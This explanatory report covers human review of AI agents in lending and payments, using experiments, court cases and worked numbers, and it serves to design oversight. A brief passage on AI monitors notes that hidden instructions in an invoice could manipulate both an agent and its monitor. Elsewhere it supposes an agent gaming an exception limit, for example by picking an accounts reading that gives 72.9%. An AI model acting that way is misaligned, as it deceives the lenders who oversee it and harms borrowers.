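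The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether people correct biased advice about whom to hire or lend to. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an online experiment in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 in banking and 706 in human resources.

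For the lending half, the researchers gave members of the public a loan worth €4.30, which tripled when the borrower invested it, and observed how much each borrower chose to send back. They trained a machine-learning model to predict who would repay well. A "generic" version used the borrower's gender and nationality, while a "fair" version left them out. The generic version strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

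Each professional picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The screen showed each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. About a third of the professionals decided without AI. The others also saw a row of plus and minus signs showing how the AI rated each characteristic, and an overall grade. Some had a generic version of the AI, and the researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended partly on how an applicant they had chosen performed.

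Despite the warning, the professionals followed the discriminatory generic AI as often as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. Those using the fair version showed no such preference, and those using the generic version favoured men. The generic version also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair version didn't reduce bias over nationality.

The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), adds that the professionals' ratings of the AI's fairness and accuracy didn't differ between the two versions. A bank might therefore learn little about whether an agent is trustworthy by asking its reviewers if they trust it.

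The professionals didn't follow the AI very closely, although these results look like automation bias. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. An earlier summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), says more strongly that the overseers largely ignored the AI.

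People can ignore most of a system's advice and still absorb its bias, because small effects in the same direction add up. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 choices between a man and a similar woman, and an AI's advice raises the share of men chosen from 48% to 53%. The lender then picks 500 more men, even though the advice did not change the great majority of choices. Even if a reviewer often disagrees with an agent, her disagreements help only if they fall on the agent's mistakes.

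### How closely does this resemble a credit desk?

The participants were realistic, since half worked in banking and 55% of all participants often used decision-support software. The task was much less realistic, because loan officers don't usually choose between two strangers based on six facts, and they can ask for another payslip. The experiment also measured discrimination, and a reviewer who fails to correct a bias against women might still notice that an agent has counted a salary twice.

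Another difference is that the AI in the experiment gave grades, while an agent built on a language model can write a persuasive paragraph and choose which documents to mention. Persuasive writing might make reviewers more trusting, or it might give them more claims to check. The experiment doesn't show which effect is stronger.

More recent research on language models in lending has mostly left this question open. The 2026 study by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, for example, tested when a model should pass a case to a person but assumed that the person would always be right. The fraud-rule agent in the Financial Stability Board's draft is closer to a working payments desk, because the bank's analysts must approve each rule it proposes. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports the fall in the bank's fraud losses but not how many rules the analysts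 refused, or how many of those refusals were right. Other banks could learn more about the value of the review from those two numbers than from the fall in losses.

There are reasonable arguments for human judgement in lending. HIIG, a German research institute, considers it indispensable in credit decisions, particularly ambiguous ones. Professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre after the experiment also believed they were better than AI at judging individual circumstances. Most would have done better in the experiment by following the AI, but they had no documents or conversations to draw on. A fairer test would let reviewers investigate each case as they do at work.

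### How three people approved Citibank's mistake

Citibank's payment to the lenders of Revlon, an American cosmetics company, involved no AI agent. Citibank handled payments between Revlon and its lenders on a $1.8 billion loan, according to the federal appeal court's judgment in *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (Second Circuit, 2022). Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one, and Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest they had earned so far. Citibank's task on 11 August 2020 was to pass on that interest.

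The easiest way to pay the interest in the loan software, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the principal, about $894 million, to a "wash account", an internal account that kept the money inside the bank.

Citibank required three people to approve the transaction, a procedure it called "six-eye" approval. A contractor in India entered the payment, his team manager checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. The team knew the principal was supposed to stay in the bank. But most payments in this software went to outsiders, so the software sent money out unless the person entering the payment overrode the default. All three approved an entry that didn't keep the principal in the bank, and the $894 million went to the lenders.

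They were also working quickly. The team received the instruction to proceed at 4:54 pm, and the money left at about 6 pm.

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Lenders holding about $500 million of it refused. The trial judge ruled for them in 2021, relying on a New York rule that sometimes lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt. In September 2022 the Second Circuit overturned the ruling because the loan wasn't due for another three years and the lenders had notice of the mistake. Law360's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) quotes the court's finding of "inquiry notice", which roughly means the payment was strange enough that the lenders should have asked about it. By December, Citibank had settled with all ten remaining lenders, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

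The facts that made the payment strange were easy to find outside the payment screen. People in the market believed Revlon was deeply insolvent, and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value. Someone who asked how such a company could suddenly repay $894 million would probably have stopped the transfer without understanding the software. A fixed program could also have caught the error by comparing the money Revlon had sent, which covered the interest, with the much larger amount about to go out.

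One famous failure shows why adding reviewers may help less than a bank expects, though it can't show how often six-eye (three-person) approval works, because the mistakes reviewers caught never reached a court. If three reviewers each catch 60% of mistakes independently, only 6.4% get past all three. But if a fifth of all mistakes don't show on the screen the reviewers share, about 21% get past all three, even if each reviewer still catches 60% overall by catching 75% of the visible ones. A fourth reviewer looking at the same screen couldn't bring this below 20%.

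### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Volume is the most obvious reason reviewers miss mistakes. A reviewer with 400 proposals a day doesn't have time to open the documents, which is why the OCC asks whether reviewers have enough capacity. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, writing for the consultancy Deloitte, warn that staff may over-trust an agent when its interface or explanations are poor, and that rubber-stamping is a particular danger in high-volume work. They give no data on how often this happens.

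An accurate agent can also make careful review harder. If a reviewer handles 150 proposals a day and 0.2% are wrong, she sees a mistake about once every three days. On all the other proposals, skimming leads to the same result as checking thoroughly and takes less time, so it would take unusual discipline to keep reading every bank statement.

The reviewer may also depend on information that the agent selected. For the nurse refused over one unusual payslip, the agent's summary might show an income of 1,300, debt payments at 58% of income and a limit of 40%. The arithmetic is right, so the summary gives the reviewer no reason to open the other payslips, which would reveal the mistake.

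Reviewers may also have a personal interest in approving. Approving might take one click, while refusing means writing an explanation and perhaps arguing with a sales manager. A customer who is wrongly refused complains that week, whereas the loss from a wrongly approved loan may not appear for three years, by which time the reviewer may have another job. In the interviews by Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer, generally put its interests before their own view of fairness, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If a bank's managers measure reviewers by cases closed per hour, the bank should expect similar loyalty to that target.

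The report also cites research in which people didn't necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm, possibly because they pass responsibility to whoever told them to use it. The same could happen between colleagues, with the person entering a payment relying on the checker and the checker relying on the approver.

Finally, many reviewers never learn whether their decisions were right. The professionals in the interviews complained about this and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. Without feedback, a reviewer could repeat the same mistake for years and become more confident in it.

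### Why a 99% approval rate proves very little

The approval rate is the easiest measure to collect, so banks may be tempted to judge reviewers by it. Suppose three desks each receive 1,000 proposals and approve 990:

| Desk | Wrong proposals | Wrong ones refused | Good ones refused | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful reviewers | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Poor agent, careless reviewers | 60 | 6 | 4 | 54 |
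| Perfect agent, needless refusals | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The approval rate is 99% at every desk, but the second lets through 54 mistakes and the third would do better without its reviewers. In the terms of the earlier formula, the share of proposals that reviewers refuse is:

*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

A 1% refusal rate fits many combinations of the agent's error rate (*p*), the share of mistakes caught (*r*) and the share of good proposals blocked (*f*), so the bank needs more information to determine which combination is correct.

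At each desk, a senior colleague could re-examine the ten refusals in an afternoon. If eight were right, and separate tests show that reviewers catch about 60% of mistakes, then the desk received about 13 wrong proposals and approved about five of them.

Changes in the reviewers' approval rate are more useful than its level. If the rate rises from 96% to 99% in the month after the bank doubles the reviewers' workload, fatigue is a more likely explanation than an improvement in the agent. It is also worth investigating when two reviewers approve at different rates despite receiving cases at random from the same pool, although the stricter reviewer isn't necessarily better.

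The bank should also track reversals, meaning decisions that someone changes after a complaint, a loss or a second look. Reversals are evidence of actual errors, but they come slowly, and some errors take much longer to show up than others. A supplier who doesn't receive her money complains within days, whereas a borrower who got a loan he can't afford may say nothing until he misses a payment. A low reversal rate on last month's loans is therefore almost no evidence that the decisions were right.

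### Testing reviewers with planted mistakes

A bank can measure how many mistakes reviewers catch by mixing known-bad proposals into the ordinary queue. If reviewers reject 30 of 50, they catch about 60%, but with so few tests the true rate might be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. With 200 tests and the same result, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. At $25 a review, 200 tests cost $5,000, which seems cheap given that the whole review system depends on the catch rate.

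The planted mistakes need to resemble the agent's real ones. For example, the bank could use an invoice that the agent misread last year, with the names and amounts changed. An obvious error, such as a $9 million payment to a plumber, tests only whether the reviewer is paying attention at all. The bank should also include some mistakes that are visible only in the original documents. Comparing how often reviewers catch these and the obvious ones shows whether they open the documents.

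If the bank plants only wrong proposals, a reviewer who refuses everything will look perfect. The bank therefore has to mix in proposals that look odd but are sound, such as a payment to a regular supplier that has really changed its bank account. It also has to make sure that approving a test doesn't send out money, so the payment system should recognise test payments and block them.

Tests with planted mistakes can overstate how many mistakes reviewers normally catch. If one proposal in 20 is a planted mistake but only one in 500 is a real one, reviewers will be more alert than they would be without the tests. The extra alertness helps as long as the testing continues. If the bank tests everyone for two weeks in March and then stops, reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of mistakes during the rest of the year than they did in March.

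Reviewers should know that the bank plants mistakes, but not which ones are planted, and should see their results soon afterwards. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Using the results mainly to punish reviewers would be unwise, because a nervous reviewer's safest response is to refuse anything unusual, including many good proposals.

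### Deciding before seeing the proposal

Another remedy is to have the reviewer judge the case before she sees what the agent proposed. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals saw the AI's grades beside the applicants' details, so they could not form an independent view of each pair. At a lender, the reviewer could open the file, record her decision and only then see the agent's recommendation. If the two differ, she or a colleague has to explain which is right.

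Reviewers take longer when they decide without seeing the agent's recommendation. If an independent decision takes 12 minutes and an ordinary review takes four, requiring independent decisions in 1,000 cases would add about 133 hours. Requiring them in a random 100 of those cases would add about 13 hours, and the results would show how much the recommendation influences reviewers in the other 900.

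In a lighter version, the reviewer enters one important fact before seeing the agent's recommendation. For the nurse's loan, this could be the nurse's normal monthly income, taken from the payslips. If the reviewer enters 2,600 and the agent used 1,300, the software flags the difference. Entering one fact is easier than deciding the whole case, and it is fairly hard to do without opening the documents.

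Reviewers who decide independently still bring their own biases. In the experiment, professionals working without AI favoured Germans and women, and participants' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring overrides and final outcomes as well as testing the AI. If a loan officer overrules the agent mainly to approve people from her own town, each decision may have a plausible explanation, and the pattern will appear only when someone looks at, say, 200 of them together.

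The bank can also give reviewers better rules for overriding. "Use your judgement" gives them no more guidance than the professionals in the interviews had. A more useful rule might be to overrule the agent when a document contradicts a figure it used, or when the reviewer knows a relevant fact that isn't in the file, and to record which reason applied. The bank can then use these records to correct the agent.

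### Mistakes that never reach a reviewer

Even a perfect reviewer can catch mistakes only in the cases the agent escalates. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 payments and sends the riskiest 1,000 to a person. If the agent is wrong on 5% of those, the reviewers see 50 mistakes. If it is wrong on 1% of the other 9,000, another 90 mistakes go through without review. Reviewers who catch 60% of the mistakes they see would stop 30 of the 140, or about 21%.

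To find out how many mistakes the agent makes alone, the bank has to check a random sample of the actions that nobody reviewed. In this example, a sample of 300 would contain about three mistakes. That is too few for a precise error rate, so the bank should combine samples from several months. It should also record whether each mistake ought to have triggered an escalation. If two of the three involved new payees, the bank may need to change its triggers to catch such payments, a problem that training reviewers wouldn't reveal.

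The people who check the sample need the original documents and plenty of time. If they work at the same speed and from the same summaries as the ordinary reviewers, they will miss the same mistakes, and the bank will think the agent is more accurate than it is.

### The cost of review

Careful review is expensive compared with running the agent. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion article by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. The fees for processing text with an AI model made up 20% to 25%. A bank that wants to reduce these costs will therefore look first at cutting human review.

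The percentage is easy to misuse. It comes from customer service, where many answers are easy to correct, and it could be quite different in lending or payments. It also doesn't show the total cost. If an enquiry costs $1 with the agent and $6 without it, 72 cents of oversight is a good deal even though it makes up most of the cost. And if AI fees fall by half next year, the share spent on people will rise even if the bank hires no one.

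Wei argues that banks need evidence on where human intervention catches real problems, changes what the agent does, or merely adds delay. This is a better basis for cutting costs than the share alone. Suppose a bank spends $30,000 a month on reviewing address corrections and $30,000 on reviewing new payees. If planted tests and past losses show that the address reviews prevent $2,000 of losses and the payee reviews prevent $90,000, the bank should move most of the address reviewers to payees. Cutting both by a third would save the same $20,000 as cutting two-thirds of the address reviews, but would lead to far larger losses.

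He also accepts that a checkpoint may still be necessary for audit or accountability even if it rarely changes anything. That is reasonable, but the bank should then not count it as protection against errors, because someone who signs for a payment so that the bank knows whom to ask later may catch almost none of them.

### Can another AI system check the agent?

Because people are slow and expensive, some regulators and consultants propose using AI systems to monitor agents. According to The Asian Banker, the Financial Stability Board accepted in its June draft that monitoring every step in real time becomes impractical as agents spread, since one agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. The Board expected AI monitors to alert people when an agent's performance breached a limit or its behaviour changed. People would concentrate on setting the agent's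 boundaries, an arrangement the Board called human-in-command.

The Asian Banker reports that some members of the International Organization of Securities Commissions, a body of market regulators, are experimenting with "AI as a judge" to assess other systems. Goss and colleagues describe "guardian agents" that could monitor other agents and flag policy violations or ambiguous decisions for further review.

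An AI monitor can read every payslip in every file and, unlike a tired employee, give the last file of the day the same treatment as the first. But it may share the agent's errors, especially if both run on the same model or on models with similar training. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, and a monitor catches 80% of mistakes in general tests. If half of the agent's mistakes come from a misreading that the monitor shares, the monitor will miss those 50 and catch 80% of the other 50, or 40 in total. A thief who hides instructions in an invoice might also manipulate both systems with the same text.

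According to The Asian Banker, the draft also warns that reliance on a few AI providers could push many institutions into behaving alike in a downturn. Similarly, if one bank uses the same provider's models to make decisions and to check them, the check could be less independent than it looks. Using a model from a different company for the check should help, but the bank would still have to measure how much.

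Giving a monitor different information may help more than using a different model. A monitor that reads only the agent's summary is in the same position as a hurried reviewer, but one that checks the bank's own records can find a missing payslip or an old account number. For some errors, a fixed program works even better. A program that compares money in with money out, for example, could have prevented Citibank's mistake.

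False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are wrong. A monitor that catches 80% of the mistakes and wrongly flags 2% of the good actions would send reviewers 2,078 alerts, of which only 80 would be real. With about 96% of their cases containing nothing wrong, reviewers would again be encouraged to rubber-stamp. The bank could make the monitor less sensitive, which would let more mistakes through, or have it rank the alerts so that reviewers start with the actions most likely to cause a large loss.

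The draft kept a stricter standard for agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money. Above a set value, it called for human approval or two separate authorisations. Institutions and individuals remained accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring. A bank that wants to replace a reviewer with a monitor should therefore test both on the same planted mistakes, including some the agent has made before, and compare what each misses.

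## Which underwriting exceptions should go to a person?

A person should decide most underwriting exceptions, especially when the reason depends on judgement or on knowledge that isn't in the file. An agent could reasonably approve a limited number of small exceptions if a document can prove the reason. The evidence for human discretion is mixed. In one large experiment people improved on a machine's recommendations, and in another they made worse loans than a machine did.

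### What counts as an exception

A lender's credit policy limits whom it lends to and on what terms. Most exceptions break one of five kinds of rule:

| Rule | Example of a breach | Reason a lender might accept |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | Payments take up 42% of income, against a limit of 40% | Large savings |
| Collateral | Loan is 85% of the house's value, against a limit of 80% | Very secure income and few other debts |
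| Credit history | Missed payments two years ago, when the policy asks for three clean years | The borrower was in hospital and has since caught up |
| Pricing | Rate of 7.5%, when the policy sets 8% | A rival's written offer |
| Documentation | One year of accounts instead of two | The business is new but has signed orders |

An underwriter who wants an exception usually writes a short justification and sends it to someone with more authority than an ordinary loan of that size requires. The lender then records the exception in a register and reports the totals to its credit committee. If exceptions rise from 4% of new loans to 9%, either the policy is out of date or staff are ignoring it.

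The lender should count both the loans that break a rule and the total number of breaches. If 30 out of 1,000 new loans break one rule and ten break two, there are 40 such loans but 50 breaches. The ten loans that break two rules deserve the most attention, because a borrower with both high debts and a patchy credit history has less to fall back on if something goes wrong.

Refusing an applicant who meets every rule is also an exception to the policy. Lenders are less likely to count these cases because a loan they never made can't go bad. But the applicant loses a loan she qualified for, so an agent that proposes such a refusal should send it to a person too.

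### Why an agent's exceptions differ from a credit score

Unlike a credit score, which leaves the policy's limits in place, an agent that proposes an exception argues for setting aside one of those limits and chooses which facts to present.

The effort of writing a justification used to limit the number of exceptions. If a justification takes two hours to write, an underwriter will write one only for applicants she believes in. An agent could write 500 overnight. If it searches every refused file for a reason to lend, it will find one in most of them, such as rising sales or a long relationship with the bank. Such a reason is much weaker evidence for lending when the agent has searched every file for one. The credit committee can help by setting a list of acceptable reasons in advance and requiring the agent to include the best reasons against each exception.

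Past exceptions are also poor training data. Suppose a lender has capped debt payments at 40% of income for ten years. The few borrowers it accepted at 45% were people an underwriter had picked for some good reason, and most of them repaid. A model trained on these records could wrongly treat everyone at 45% as safe.

### What the European guidelines require

The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes common standards for bank supervision in the EU, and its *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020) are still in force. One of their passages, reproduced on the wiki page *Credit Decision Making* in Open Risk Manual, requires a bank to set out the powers and limits of each person and any automated model that makes credit decisions. An agent that approves exceptions would presumably count as such a model, so the bank should document the agent's authority as clearly as a loan officer's.

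In its replies to comments on the draft guidelines, the EBA (2020) clarified that lenders can use automatic models, such as scorecards, for small loans if the models meet certain governance requirements. This suggests that loan size matters, but it doesn't settle whether an agent may approve a small loan that breaks the lender's policy.

Open Risk Manual's *Objectivity and impartiality in credit decision-making* requires banks to address conflicts of interest and oversee the people who make credit decisions. Conflicts are common with exceptions because the person who most wants the exception is often paid to bring in the loan. The wording of these requirements may change, as the EBA (2026) opened a consultation in February on simplifying its credit-risk framework.

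### Suppliers who could adjust a machine's credit limits

Two large randomised studies compare human discretion with a machine's decisions. Both used models from before the current generation of AI, and neither involved an agent.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 trade creditors, which are companies that let their customers pay for goods later. A firm called Credit2B used a neural network to give these lenders a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. On 30 November 2018 the researchers gave a random half of the lenders an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended limit, and Credit2B told them to use it to reflect their expertise and private information. The other lenders saw no change.

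The lenders with the slider began to deviate more from the recommendations. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, but didn't lend more overall. In the next two months, payment defaults fell by 13% more among their customers than among the other lenders' customers.

The improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no public accounts or social media pages. For other companies, people did not measurably improve on the machine's recommendation. When many suppliers were competing for a customer, the lenders with the slider did worse on late payments. They may have accepted this risk to win business, since their orders grew by 68% more than the other group's.

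Costello and colleagues measured outcomes for only two months, so their results are weak evidence about five-year loans. They also didn't register before the experiment which customer groups they would compare, so the finding about hard-to-research companies is less certain than the overall result. Costello served on Credit2B's advisory board.

The lenders without the slider also had some discretion. Before the experiment, some could already depart from the recommended limit, with or without a manager's approval. The study therefore compares more discretion with less and can't show how a fully automated lender would have done.

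### Car loans approved by people and by a program

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) describes an experiment in which a large American car lender randomly sent each application either to a human underwriter or to a program that decided by itself. The experiment covered about two million applications from 4,000 dealerships and led to about 140,000 loans.

The program's loans earned a profit of about 29.1%, compared with 26.4% for the loans that people approved. Its borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default. They also paid interest rates 0.44 points higher on average, so some of the extra profit probably came from charging borrowers more.

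The published version of *Rise of the Machines* found that people and the program did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse than the program on riskier and more complex ones. This weakens the case for a bank leaving easy loans to software and giving people the hard ones.

The most useful result for exceptions concerns loans just below a limit in the lender's policy. When a high-risk borrower's loan exceeded 125% of the car's value ($25,000 on a $20,000 car), the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge a higher rate. Just below that limit, human underwriters took on riskier borrowers than the program did and charged them less. After three years, the program's loans just below the limit had a default rate eight percentage points lower than the human underwriters' loans.

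Jansen and colleagues attribute this to the underwriters' incentives. The lender had to outbid rivals for each loan, and a risky borrower just below the line could still get a competitive rate. The rule on exceptions therefore seems to have encouraged underwriters to take risks on loans that didn't need an exception.

A lender that checks only its exceptions would miss this, so it should also count the loans just inside each limit. If it makes 300 loans between 123% and 125% of a car's value and only 40 between 125% and 127%, someone should look at how staff or agents arrived at those figures. An agent with a target for approvals could learn the same habit much faster than an underwriter.

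### Why the two studies disagree

Costello and colleagues let people adjust a machine's recommendation, while the car lender's underwriters competed with the machine. People can be useful for adjusting a machine's recommendations even if they do worse than the machine on their own.

The people also had different information. A supplier may talk to a customer every week and notice that the customer has started ordering more. A car-loan underwriter gets an application from a dealership for someone she has never met, so she has little to add to what the program can read.

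The two studies have similar findings on incentives. Human discretion worked badly when lenders were competing for a borrower, whether the person was moving a slider or approving a car loan.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of small-business lending, fits this explanation. It used records from a financial technology company whose loan officers make the final decision after an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used more soft information, meaning facts that don't fit into a standard form. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. *AI-assisted Lending* (2026), a set of discussion slides about the study, gives examples of soft information such as a firm's prospects, family support, referrals and explanations for a lawsuit or a dip in cash flow.

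How loan officers treat an AI recommendation may also matter. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu in which officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations.

A bank should send an exception to someone who can find out something the agent doesn't know, and who earns nothing extra if the loan goes ahead. People's advantage in finding things out may shrink as agents improve. An agent can ask a shop owner why her sales fell in March and read her reply, which older models couldn't do. But a local loan officer may be better at telling whether the reply is true.

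### Do language models treat similar applicants alike?

An agent that reads names and letters can also pick up clues about a borrower's race. In an early experiment cited in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang measured racial disparities in mortgage underwriting by language models and looked at ways to reduce them.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) compared the mortgage rates that several language models recommended for simulated Black and white applicants. In one comparison using a short prompt, the recommended rate differed by race in 51% of cases. A longer prompt with more financial information generally made the differences smaller and less frequent, even though it stated the applicant's race directly. The gaps varied between models and sometimes favoured the Black applicant. A bank that changes its agent's instructions or underlying model should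 therefore test for bias again.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair have the same credit score, income and loan, but one has a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans. As the title indicates, the study separates the fairness of a model's decisions from bias in its internal workings. If a model can be biased internally while its decisions look fair, it could pass one fairness test and still be unfair in a different task.

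Requests for exceptions differ from the applications in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, which contain a few standard facts, such as location and loan amount. A request for an exception includes an explanation, and the agent has to decide whether it justifies breaking a rule. Two borrowers could give the same explanation for a missed payment and get different answers.

A bank can test this with its own files. Suppose it takes 200 past requests for exceptions and makes two copies of each, identical except that one has a white-sounding name and the other a Black-sounding name. The agent treats both copies the same way in 170 pairs. It recommends the exception only for the white-sounding name in 25 pairs, and only for the Black-sounding name in 5. That split would be very unlikely by chance. An agent may give different answers to the same file, so the bank should also run some identical copies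 to measure that variation.

### What went wrong at Earnest

In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's attorney general had accused it of lending unfairly through both its models and its staff. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception to a model's recommendation, according to the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. The state alleged that, in practice, ordinary underwriters could overrule the model until 2018 on whether to lend and at what price.

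Earnest's underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written guidance on how to weigh them. For instance, an applicant with a job at a top law firm could get a discount that her score didn't justify. The company had no written policy for making exceptions and no practice for recording them. The state said that, as a result, some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes.

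The state also alleged that one of Earnest's models penalised applicants from colleges whose former students often defaulted, which it said hurt Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest allegedly designed a later model at least partly to copy earlier decisions that the state considered arbitrary. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) also alleges that the company failed to test its models for disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage.

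A bank that trains an agent on its old exceptions could easily repeat this mistake. If loan officers made exceptions mainly for people who reminded them of themselves, the agent will learn to favor the same kinds of people. The bank would then apply the officers' bias to every applicant, including those the officers never met.

Adding a human approver wouldn't have solved Earnest's alleged problems, since some of them came from human discretion. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for fairness and review its underwriters' decisions every year, put controls on underwriters' overrides, and keep records of each decision for four years. These terms bind only Earnest, but other lenders have reason to read them. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, a law-firm note, describes the case as part of a rise in state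 enforcement after the federal government scaled back its own.

### A bakery slightly over the limit

Suppose a bakery wants to borrow $120,000 over five years at 9% to buy an oven. The lender's policy limits a small firm's debt payments to 70% of the cash it has available to pay them. The bakery has $72,000 a year available and already pays $24,000 of that on other loans. The new loan would cost about $29,900 a year, bringing its total debt payments to 75% of its available cash.

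The owner has a good case for an exception. A hospital has signed a two-year contract to buy her bread, and she expects this to add $10,000 a year. If she is right, the payments would take up about 66% of the bakery's cash.

An agent can do most of the preparation. It can check the accounts against the bank statements, read the contract, and work out the ratio with and without the hospital's money. It should also look for reasons to refuse the loan. For example, the contract might let the hospital cancel with 30 days' notice, and it ends three years before the loan does.

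The agent could also offer the bakery a loan within the policy, either about $106,000 over five years or the full $120,000 over six. The smaller loan would leave the owner $14,000 short of the oven's price. The six-year loan would bring the ratio down to 69% but cost about $6,300 more in interest.

The agent should tell her that she can still ask for the exception. Otherwise it could make the lender's exception count look good by moving every borrower to a longer loan, much as the car-loan underwriters kept risky borrowers just below 125%. The six-year loan would need no exception, but the bakery would owe money for longer and still depend on the same hospital.

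If the bakery's owner wants the exception, a senior underwriter should decide. The underwriter's authority has to cover the bakery's total debt to the lender, and she shouldn't be the relationship manager who gets a bonus for the deal. She is better able than the agent to visit the bakery or ask the hospital's buyer whether he was happy with his last supplier. If she approves the exception, she might require the owner to report any change to the contract.

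The lender should record:

- the rule the loan breaks and by how much, here 75% against 70%
- the agent's recommendation and the evidence for and against it
- the other loans it offered
- who decided and why
- the final terms, and later whether the bakery repaid

The last item will eventually show whether contracts like the hospital's are a good reason to lend. If the underwriter refuses, these records also help the lender give the owner an accurate reason.

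### Should a person decide every exception?

Lenders have a good argument for sending every exception to a person. If an agent approves exceptions on its own, even small breaches can add up to a new credit policy. Discretion over exceptions can also turn into discrimination, so it helps to have a named person who must explain each one. And if exceptions are only 4% of loans, reviewing them all may take little time.

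The main argument against sending exceptions to a person is that the reviewer may not improve the decisions. In the car-loan study, people did worst on risky, complex loans, and many exceptions are risky and complex. Some other exceptions are so simple that an underwriter has almost nothing to judge, such as a borrower at 71% who will finish paying off a van in four months.

As a compromise, the credit committee can set an exception band, a narrow range outside the policy in which the agent may lend if certain conditions hold. For the bakery's lender, the band might cover loans of up to $50,000 to firms whose debt payments are 70% to 73% of their cash. The firm would have to meet every other rule and have a reason from a short list, such as an existing loan that ends within six months. The agent could approve at most 20 of these loans a month, worth no more than $800,000 in total. A person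 would still decide the bakery's loan, because it is too large and its ratio is too high.

The value of review in the band depends on how well reviewers tell good loans from bad ones. Suppose the agent proposes 20 loans a month, averaging $40,000, and 6% of such loans go bad. Each bad loan costs the lender $20,000, each good loan earns it $4,000, and each review costs $80. Reviewers who refused 30% of the bad loans and 10% of the good ones would prevent $7,200 a month in losses, but the lender would lose $7,520 in profit and spend $1,600 on staff time, leaving it $1,920 worse off. If they refused half of the bad loans instead, the lender would be $2,880 better off.

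If the loans were five times bigger, the losses avoided and the profits lost would both be roughly five times bigger, and only the staff time would matter less. The reviewers with the poorer record would still lose money. So it makes sense to choose cases for review both by size and by whether a person can learn something new about the borrower.

The monthly cap limits the damage if the committee has misjudged the band. Loans take time to go bad, so the committee should allow for this delay when it sets the cap. If it takes nine months to notice a problem, the agent could already have lent $7.2 million to 180 firms.

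Some lenders dislike caps of this kind. A reply published as the EBA's *Response to consultation Paper on draft Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* objected to limits on how many credit decisions staff could make under delegated authority. It argued that such limits slow down service and don't reflect the quality of the staff. The objection is fair for loan officers, who can only read so many files, but weaker for agents. The lender can also avoid most of the delay by sending extra cases to a person once the agent reaches its cap. Refusing those cases would be unfair to borrowers who applied late in the month.

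A more serious objection is that 73% will become the real limit. Brokers will learn about the band and present their clients to fit it, and an agent might choose whichever reading of the accounts produces 72.9%. The lender can reduce this risk by having a fixed program calculate the ratio from the original records and by watching for a cluster of loans just below 73%.

A narrow band with a cap seems better than sending every exception to a person, provided the agent has passed tests like the one with paired names. People should decide every exception until the agent has a track record. After that, they should still decide any case that breaks two rules, relies on a forecast or uses a reason that isn't on the committee's list.

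The lender could compare the two arrangements by sending a random half of the cases in the band to people. A small lender would have to wait a long time for a clear result. With 20 cases a month, each half would contain 120 loans after a year, and only about seven of those would go bad, so one half could have four bad loans and the other ten by chance. Late payments in the first few months would give an earlier but less reliable indication. If borrowers in the band repay as well as everyone else for several years, the committee could raise the limit to 73%, and their loans would no longer need an exception.

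## Who should approve a restructuring for a borrower in difficulty?

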